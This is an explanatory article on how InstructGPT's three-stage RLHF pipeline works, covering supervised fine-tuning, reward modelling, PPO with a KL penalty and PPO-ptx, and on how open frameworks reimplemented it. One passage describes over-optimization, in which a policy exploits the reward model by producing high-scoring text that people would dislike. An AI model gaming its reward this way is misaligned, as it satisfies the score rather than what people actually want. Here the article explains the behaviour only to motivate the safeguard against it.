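# Open reimplementations of the InstructGPT training pipeline

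## How does the InstructGPT training pipeline work?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict how a text continues. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three stages of further training. First, people write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare answers that models have produced, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model toward answers that the second one scores highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with ChatGPT later that year.

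In OpenAI's own evaluation, human labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The labelers even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI published the method but not the code or the trained models. Other groups have since published their own implementations of the pipeline.

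Most of those parts predate InstructGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same three stages at OpenAI to train models that summarize Reddit posts, and InstructGPT adopted that approach with few changes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with a November 2026 edition) describes RLHF as one component of the longer process developers use to train assistants today, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

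### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

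Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response.

A model trained only on general text will continue a prompt in any way such text might. Lambert shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given an opening about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

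Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects much of this by imitation. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses to a range of prompts, and training then raised the probability of each demonstrated token given the tokens before it. In other words, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully prepared set of texts. The result is the SFT model.

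Imitation has weaknesses that more demonstrations do not remove. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this loss does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. Demonstrations are also expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

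### The reward model

The second stage uses such comparisons to train a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single score $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, instead of a probability for each possible next token. The training data contain no target scores, only pairs of responses in which a labeler preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$.

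To get from pairs to scores, the method assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the pairwise loss

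$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the comparison data. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the pair contributes a loss of about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the right order.

Unlike in the summarization work, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each InstructGPT prompt, because one ranking yields many comparisons. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, or between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The loss averages over these pairs, and all the pairs from one prompt go into the same training step.

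The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers have to set it themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. A more serious limitation is that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, while a single score function treats them all as if they shared one set of preferences. The reward model is thus an estimate of a noisy target, and the next stage optimizes hard against that estimate.

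### The reward and its KL penalty

In the third stage, the language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Each token it generates counts as one action. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It receives a prompt and generates a response, the reward model scores that response, and the episode ends.

Maximizing the score alone would invite trouble. The reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, and a policy that moves far outside that range can find text with a high score that people would dislike. This is over-optimization: the score rises while the quality that people would judge falls. The pipeline therefore keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model, and deducts something from the reward as the policy moves away from it. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

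$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. Besides holding the policy near text that the reward model can judge, the penalty discourages it from collapsing onto one narrow kind of response.

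Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty splits into one term per token. The reward-model score has no such split, so the code adds it at the last token only:

$$R_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

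Hugging Face's blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives a numerical example. The prompt is the single token "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every penalty is zero. The table shows a possible state after an update, with $\beta = 0.15$ and a reward-model score of 0.4.

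| Token | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | −0.15 × change | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 | | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 | | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | −0.095 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The policy has raised the probability of "would" from about 2.1% to 3.9%, and the resulting penalty deducts nearly a quarter of the score. The other two tokens have become less likely than under the reference model, so their penalties are negative and add a small bonus. This can happen because individual terms in the estimate of the KL divergence can be negative, even though the divergence itself cannot. The three rewards add up to 0.361, the same total as the formula for the whole response gives.

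The penalty has to be subtracted, as it is in the formula of Stiennon and colleagues and in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a later reproduction of the summarization work. Hugging Face prints it with a plus sign, which would make the rewards −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495 and would encourage the policy to move away from the reference model.

### The value model and the advantage

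Almost all of the reward in the example comes at the token "would", though the earlier tokens may have contributed just as much to it. Credit is even harder to assign in long responses, where the model makes hundreds of choices but receives only one score. A score of 0.4 also means little by itself, because it may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one.

Another network, the value model, addresses both problems. At each position, it uses the text so far, $s_t$, to predict the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. It is trained to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Huang and colleagues describe the trained value model as effectively a reward model for single tokens, since it estimates partway through a response how the whole response will turn out. In InstructGPT, the value model is initialized with the reward model's weights.

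With these predictions the algorithm can compute an advantage for each token: how much better the token turned out than the value model expected. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old one. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but both OpenAI projects set it to 1, so a reward at the end of a response counts in full at the beginning of the response.

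The one-step estimate is only as good as the value model. The opposite approach adds up all the rewards that actually followed and subtracts the initial prediction. That removes the dependence on later predictions, but the sum contains the luck of every later draw and so varies a great deal from sample to sample. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a blend of the two, which they developed on simulated walking robots:

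$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step estimate remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the actual rewards minus $V(s_t)$. Values in between give less noise than $\lambda = 1$ but add some bias from an imperfect value model.

To continue the example, suppose the value model predicts 0.30 before the comma, 0.28 before "he" and 0.35 before "would" (all invented numbers). The final prediction is zero because nothing follows the last token. The one-step estimates are then 0.030, 0.076 and −0.045. At $\lambda = 0$, "he" has a positive advantage of 0.076 because the prediction rose after it. At $\lambda = 1$, its advantage falls to 0.031 because it also includes the negative estimate for "would". At $\lambda = 0.95$, it is 0.033.

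### PPO's ratio and clipped objective

Each update aims to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the update is harder to choose. Sampling responses from a large model is slow, so making several updates from each batch saves time. But the batch came from the policy before those updates, and its advantages become less reliable as the policy changes.

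Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a method for limiting that change. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define for each token the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio equals 1 before the first update. PPO then maximizes

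$$L_{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the stated range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

If a token's ratio has risen to 1.5 and its advantage is positive, the minimum selects the clipped term, $1.2\,\hat{A}_t$, which no longer depends on the policy and so provides no gradient to raise the token's probability further. If the advantage is negative, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, and the minimum selects the unclipped term, $1.5\,\hat{A}_t$, whose gradient still lowers the probability. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to extend a change that already looks good, but not the incentive to undo a bad one.

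Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty scored 0.74. These results show why some limit on policy updates is necessary, but not which settings suit a language model, because the networks had only two layers of 64 units.

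*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, explains that clipping restricts what the objective rewards but does not bound the ratio itself. Updates driven by other tokens can still push a token's probability past the limit.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse, but they compare the policy with different models. Clipping compares it with the version that sampled the current batch, so the reference changes with every batch. The KL penalty compares it with the SFT model, which stays fixed throughout training. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the SFT model, which could otherwise happen over thousands of small, clipped steps.

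### Four models in memory

In each round of the third stage, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the token probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value model supplies its predictions. The code then computes rewards and advantages, updates the policy and the value model, and starts again with new prompts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) names the coordination of these four models as one reason the stage is hard to train and to scale.

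| Model | Starts from | Changes during the third stage? | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Responses and their token probabilities |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | Token probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Second stage | No | One score per response |
| Value model | Reward model | Yes | A prediction at every token |

The two models being trained take up more memory than their weights alone, because the optimizer also stores a gradient and running averages for each parameter. Some programs use only three models by having the policy and the value model share one network with two outputs. Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate because updates to the value predictions could otherwise damage the policy early in training. To save memory, InstructGPT used reward and value models with 6 billion parameters each, whatever the size of the policy, partly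 also because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. With the largest policy, the four models have about 362 billion parameters in total, compared with 700 billion if all four were the policy's size.

### Mixing in pretraining: PPO-ptx

The KL penalty did not preserve everything that GPT-3 could do. Ouyang and colleagues found that the third stage made the model worse on some public language benchmarks. Their remedy was to mix ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining text into the PPO updates. The combined objective, which training maximizes, is

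$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma_{\text{ptx}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The left part is the expected reward with its KL penalty. The right part is the log-probability that the policy gives to a passage $z$ of pretraining text, weighted by $\gamma_{\text{ptx}}$. OpenAI writes this weight as $\gamma$, but it is unrelated to the discount factor. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced the performance losses on the benchmarks without lowering the labelers' preference for the model.

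OpenAI calls the variant with the extra term PPO-ptx and the variant without it PPO. "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless the paper specifies otherwise, so a program that omits the term strictly corresponds to OpenAI's PPO models, not to InstructGPT.

### What "reproduced" can mean

Claims to have reproduced this pipeline come in three strengths. The weakest is that someone has written code that runs the three stages with these losses and this reward. Such code can implement every formula above correctly and still produce a bad model. When Zheng and colleagues ran a plain version of PPO, the training losses settled and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be better.

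A stricter claim is that the new code reproduces the original's learning curves, so that quantities such as the reward and the KL divergence follow the same path during training. Hugging Face reproduced the curves of OpenAI's 2019 code, the forerunner of the summarization work, on two writing-style tasks. Matching curves are strong evidence that two programs do the same thing, because small differences in code tend to change the curves. But the comparison requires original code that still runs, or at least its logs, and OpenAI released neither for InstructGPT. The curves also track the reward model's score, not human approval.

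The claim that matters most to users is that a project reproduces OpenAI's conclusion that people prefer the outputs of the model trained with reinforcement learning to those of the SFT model or some other baseline, by a similar margin. This can hold even when the curves differ, as they will if the project starts from a different pretrained model. Huang and colleagues aimed for this kind of result in summarization, using a different family of models and their own code. However, they used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of people, so their result is evidence of human preference only to the extent that GPT-3.5's judgments match those of human readers.

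## What did OpenAI publish, and what did reimplementers have to guess?

Anyone rebuilding InstructGPT without OpenAI's code has to start from the paper. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has no appendices, but the preprint includes them, and they contain most of the numerical settings. On the NeurIPS reproducibility checklist, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" to whether they had included the code and data needed to reproduce the main results, and "Yes" to whether they had specified all the training details. The "Yes" is overstated, because even the appendices omit several settings that every implementation needs.

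### Data and labelers

OpenAI used a different set of prompts for each stage. Ouyang and colleagues give these sizes for the training data:

| Stage | Prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

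Customers typed their prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, while using an early version of InstructGPT trained only with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 per user and filtered out personal information. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

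The number of demonstrations overstates their variety, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI turned it into several training prompts by sampling different examples. The comparison data are larger than the number of prompts suggests, because each prompt's ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The total is somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

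OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to produce the demonstrations and rankings. It selected them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'.

### Settings for the first two stages

OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at $9.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the two smaller models and $5.03 \times 10^{-6}$ for the largest, then fell gradually to a tenth of that. Each step used 32 demonstrations, or 8 for the largest model. OpenAI also used dropout, randomly zeroing 20% of the network's internal signals during training to discourage memorization.

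Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for sixteen epochs, which is a lot for so little data. The loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first epoch, but they continued because more epochs improved both the reward-model scores and the labelers' ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score. A reimplementer who follows the usual practice of stopping at the lowest held-out loss may therefore get a weaker SFT model, which would make the later gain from PPO look bigger.

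OpenAI started PPO from a separate model, trained for 2 epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. It describes this model in the appendix, while the main text gives the impression that PPO starts from the 16-epoch model. The separate model also supplied the reference probabilities for the KL penalty. The 10% mixture stood out in OpenAI's tests, but otherwise the result seemed to depend little on the starting model, so starting from the 16-epoch model probably does little harm.

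The paper's main text also describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, while the appendix describes it as starting from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". According to the appendix, starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. OpenAI trained the reward model for one epoch at a learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, with 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons per step. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, while a second epoch quickly led to overfitting.

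OpenAI used this reward model with policies of every size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss but were less stable to train.

After training the reward model, OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This fixes the zero point but not the scale, which matters in the third stage because β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the score. If one reward model's scores vary twice as much as another's, it needs twice the β to strike the same balance. OpenAI's value of 0.02 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a search, but copying it does not guarantee a penalty of the same strength.

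### Settings for the third stage

The table sets InstructGPT's third stage beside that of OpenAI's earlier summarization work, as Stiennon and colleagues describe it.

| Setting | InstructGPT (2022) | Summarization (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Episodes | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Episodes per batch | 512 | 512 or 256, depending on model size |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 |
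| Policy learning rate | Constant after a short warmup | Falls linearly |
| Value model | 6 billion parameters for every policy | Same size as the policy |
| λ in the advantage estimate | Not stated | 0.95 |
| Length limit for responses | About 1,000 tokens | 48 tokens |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policy on about 31,000 distinct prompts, using each one roughly eight times. It split each of the 500 batches of 512 into 8 minibatches of 64, for about 4,000 updates in total. It clipped PPO's ratio at 0.2 and sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It set the value model's learning rate to $9 \times 10^{-6}$, or $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with the largest policy.

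OpenAI also kept a running average of the policy's weights with a decay rate of 0.992, which covers roughly the last 125 steps. The appendix does not define a step, so the average could cover the last 3% of training if a step is a minibatch update, or the last quarter if it is a whole batch.

OpenAI did not publish the learning rates of its final policies. For the two smaller models, it tried values from $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.55 \times 10^{-5}$, and every run above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged unless it included pretraining text. For the largest model, it tried only $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.74 \times 10^{-6}$. It then kept the models that labelers rated highest, so a team without labelers cannot repeat the selection.

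PPO-ptx weights the pretraining gradients by 27.8 and uses 8 pretraining examples for every episode, or about 2 million in total. In October 2022 CarperAI, the group behind the trlX framework, opened *BigModelName*, a repository of unanswered questions about InstructGPT, including why OpenAI had chosen a weight of 27.8.

In the appendix, OpenAI reports that weights of 20 or more reversed the performance losses on the affected benchmarks for the smallest model, that 27.8 worked at all three sizes, and that labelers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value. But the number is hard to transfer to other code because OpenAI's formula uses the log-probability of a whole passage, which is a sum over its tokens, while ordinary training code usually averages over tokens. For a passage of 2,000 tokens, the two conventions differ by a factor of 2,000, and OpenAI does not specify in the appendix which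 one its code used.

OpenAI chose some of the published values to suit its hardware. It used minibatches of 64 because they made better use of the processors, although 32 gave slightly better results. It used 8 pretraining examples per episode, although 32 got better ratings in preliminary experiments, because even 8 doubled the training time. A reimplementer with different hardware has no particular reason to keep either value.

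### What OpenAI posted and what it withheld

OpenAI's public *InstructGPT* repository (2022) lists a model card, sample outputs from GPT-3 and InstructGPT on public benchmarks, and links to two sets of labeling instructions. It lists no training code, model weights, customer prompts, demonstrations or rankings.

OpenAI published two sets of labeling instructions, one for the final evaluations and one for toxicity ratings. In the final evaluations, labelers prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness, but they had put helpfulness first when producing the training data. New labelers who followed the published instructions would therefore express different preferences from those used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

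Without GPT-3's weights, a reimplementer has to start from another pretrained model, which has different abilities and often splits text into different tokens. OpenAI also kept private the GPT-3 pretraining text that PPO-ptx requires. Reimplementers have to replace the rest of OpenAI's data with public prompts and comparisons. If the resulting model falls short of InstructGPT, the cause could be the base model, the data or an error in the code, and reimplementers can't test these one at a time without the original system.

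### Two older releases as substitutes

Reimplementers had code from two earlier OpenAI projects. The first, *lm-human-preferences*, accompanied *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained GPT-2 to continue text with positive sentiment or in physically descriptive language, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The release includes code for training the reward model and the policy, along with human labels and some trained models.

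OpenAI tested the code only with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, although the experiments used a version with 774 million, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The code depends on a 2019 version of the TensorFlow library, and OpenAI warns that it may no longer work. The summarization labels also have a problem, because the labelers preferred sentences copied straight from the source and the models learned to copy.

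The second release, *summarize-from-feedback*, accompanies the 2020 summarization paper. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, the filtered Reddit posts, and code for running the SFT model, the reward model and the final policy. The README doesn't explain how to train them. OpenAI released the weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter policy but not those of the 6.7-billion-parameter one, according to its *Model Card* (2020).

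This data was the most valuable part of either release for reimplementers. It let them train a reward model on the same human judgments OpenAI used and compare their policy with one of OpenAI's. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, for instance, describes a summarizer trained with CarperAI's framework on the released posts.

Code can also resolve ambiguities in a paper. Stiennon and colleagues write that they drew the starting weights of the reward model's output layer from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the network. The code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two agree if the paper's figure is a variance, as is usual in statistics, and the code's is a standard deviation, though Huang and colleagues call the paper's figure a typo. A reader who took it for a standard deviation would make these weights about 45 times too small in a network of width 2,048. InstructGPT's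 appendix gives no distribution for these weights, and there is no code to check.

### Why the older code is only indirect evidence

Ouyang and colleagues write several times that they follow the 2020 summarization work, so the natural guess for a setting they omit is its 2020 value, which for λ is 0.95. But OpenAI changed many of the settings it did document, as the comparison above shows, and a λ that suits the earlier work's four passes over each batch may not suit InstructGPT's single pass.

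The tasks differ even more. Hugging Face found from the code that every response in the 2019 style experiments had exactly 24 tokens, and that the program kept sampling even after the model had produced an end-of-response token. The program then looked for a period between tokens 16 and 24, as a workable substitute for the end of a sentence. It cut the text there, or assigned a fixed score of −1 if there was no period. An assistant, however, has to decide how long each answer should be, and code that fixes the length in advance contains no method for training that decision.

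The 2020 code stops at the end token and reads the reward-model score near that point instead of at a fixed position. The policy and value model shared a network in 2019 but had separate networks in 2020. If OpenAI revised such basic parts within a year, it could have revised others before InstructGPT. A detail that appears in both older codebases is more likely to have survived than one that appears in only one, but neither codebase can confirm what the InstructGPT code did.

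### Why wrong guesses are hard to find

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why the open-source community has found OpenAI's pipeline hard to reproduce. Small implementation details can strongly affect whether training is stable. Instruction following is hard to evaluate; their example is judging 800 lines of generated code. And the models take a long time to train, which slows every attempt to improve them.

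The three problems make each other worse. A program with a wrong guess in it may run without an error message and produce mediocre responses. Someone then has to notice that they are mediocre, find which of a dozen guesses is responsible and train again to check. Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took OpenAI 60 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to 60 days on hardware that performs a quadrillion operations per second, so retraining at that scale would be very expensive. Huang and colleagues chose to reproduce the summarization work instead because summaries are short, quick to generate and easier to judge.

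Many of the missing details are routine programming decisions. For example, sequences in a batch need a common length, so programs fill the short ones with a padding token. The code then has to exclude the padding from the loss, either by using a different token from the end token or in some other way. Many PPO programs also whiten the rewards or advantages (rescale each batch to unit variance). The InstructGPT appendix on training mentions neither padding nor whitening. The table lists the main choices for each stage.

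| Stage | Documented | Left to the reimplementer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Number and origin of prompts, epochs, learning rates, batch sizes, dropout, selection by reward-model score | Demonstrations, handling of end and padding tokens, the optimizer's ε constant |
| Reward model | Size, starting model, pairwise loss, grouping of pairs by prompt, one epoch, learning rate, zero point | Rankings, starting weights of the output layer, the token at which to read the score, scale of the scores |
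| PPO | β, episodes, batch and minibatch sizes, clipping range, temperature, value model's size and learning rate, decay rate for weight averaging | Customer prompts, λ, final policy learning rate, whitening, dropout, any clipping of the value loss, treatment of responses that never reach an end token |
| PPO-ptx | Weight of 27.8, eight pretraining examples per episode | Pretraining text, length of passages, whether to sum or average over tokens |

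## What did trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and other open frameworks build?

A reimplementer has to supply the settings missing from OpenAI's paper and also engineer the third stage carefully, because it keeps several large models in memory at once and spends much of its time generating text. Frameworks such as trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat package solutions to these problems, so the user names a pretrained model and a dataset, and the software runs the training. Their developers mostly measured memory, speed and cost, and only some tested whether the trained models gave better answers.

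### Shared layers and low-rank adapters in trlX

CarperAI built trlX for everyone from people with a single GPU to groups with many machines. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) report in *trlX* that the framework can train models with 70 billion parameters or more. It also offers several ways to save memory for people with less hardware.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. In trlX, the user can freeze the lower layers during the third stage and train only the upper ones. The policy and the reference model start as identical copies, so their frozen lower layers compute the same thing. The program stores and runs these layers once, then passes their output to a trainable set of upper layers for the policy and a frozen set for the reference model. The value model uses the same frozen lower layers. This arrangement is called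 the Hydra architecture.

Freezing half the layers and sharing them between the policy and the reference model cuts the memory needed for parameters, gradients and optimizer state by roughly 40%. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, requires four stored numbers for each trainable parameter (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages) and one for each frozen parameter. A fully trainable policy with a separate reference model therefore needs 4 + 1 = 5 numbers per policy parameter. With half the layers frozen and shared, this falls to 3, made up of 0.5 for the shared half, 2 for the policy's trainable half and 0.5 for the reference model's upper half. Training also stores fewer intermediate results, because gradients aren't computed below the lowest trainable layer.

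To test how many layers can be frozen during training, Havrilla and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a simple sentiment task, varying the share of layers they froze. At every size, the model could reach its maximum reward with about half its layers frozen, which cut memory use by nearly 50% for the larger models. Freezing all but two layers reduced the reward, especially in the larger models. The researchers suspect that large models learn most task-specific features in their middle layers.

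Low-rank adapters (LoRA) shrink the trainable part much further. Instead of changing a weight matrix $W$ directly, training learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$ is the rank of the correction. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 1$, the correction has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Rank 1 was enough to reach the maximum reward on the sentiment task. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, it reduced the trainable parameters to 0.03% of the total and memory use to about a third.

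The success of rank 1 also shows that the sentiment task requires only a small change to the model. Learning to follow instructions may require larger changes, so it may not be possible to freeze half the layers there. However, Havrilla and colleagues froze well over half in their harder experiments, on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues, where they trained only eight layers at each model size. Their largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 44 layers, so more than four fifths of them stayed frozen. They report that on harder tasks freezing sometimes led to a higher reward than training every layer.

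Havrilla and colleagues found that freezing layers kept the KL divergence lower and made training more stable, and in some cases they could remove the KL penalty. The value model has to take the shared layers from the policy, so unlike InstructGPT's, it cannot start as a full copy of the reward model.

### Sampling in trlX, and training without it

trlX has separate batch size settings for sampling and training, so users can raise the one for sampling without running out of memory during training. Generating a batch of responses can take up to ten times as long as the training computation on it, because the policy generates one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token. Larger batches make generation more efficient, since the GPU can use the same weights for many responses at once. Training needs more memory per response to store intermediate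 results for the gradients, which limits its batch size.

trlX also includes a method that needs no sampling during training, Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL). PPO is an online method, meaning that the policy keeps generating new responses to learn from. ILQL is an offline method and learns from a fixed dataset. It adds outputs to the language model that predict, for each possible next token, how much reward would follow. When the finished model writes a response, the program uses these predictions to favor the more promising tokens.

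Havrilla and colleagues trained ILQL on human comparisons, giving each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1. This worked better than using scores from a trained reward model, probably because a reward model sometimes ranks a pair incorrectly. ILQL thus replaces InstructGPT's second and third stages. It needs much less compute than PPO, and human judges rated its summaries only slightly lower than PPO's.

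Adding LoRA further reduces the compute ILQL needs. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the 20-billion-parameter model took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs to reach its maximum reward. With LoRA on its last eight layers, it reached almost the same reward in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs. That is about 7.5 GPU-hours instead of 83, although the LoRA run also used a different learning rate.

On its own, trlX covers only part of the InstructGPT pipeline. Users can supply any function as the reward. The example in the project's README, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, counts how often the word "cats" appears in a response. For training a reward model, the README refers users to a separate library, autocrit. The README lists PPO and ILQL as the available reinforcement learning algorithms and does not mention PPO-ptx.

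### DeepSpeed-Chat's claim to match InstructGPT

Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat follows OpenAI's description more closely. A single script takes a pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) claims a "one-to-one correspondence" with the three stages of InstructGPT.

DeepSpeed-Chat includes two optional features that, as Yao and colleagues point out, other projects often omitted. It can keep a running average of the policy's weights, and it is one of the few frameworks with an equivalent of PPO-ptx. Both features require extra memory and compute during training.

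The published runs follow InstructGPT less closely. Yao and colleagues used a reward model with 350 million parameters for policies of 13 billion and 66 billion parameters. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion, about 17 times as many. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so it is the same size. For the 13-billion-parameter policy, the four models have about 27 billion parameters in total, compared with 38 billion if the reward and value models had been as large as OpenAI's. Training therefore takes less compute, but a much smaller reward model may also score the policy's answers less accurately.

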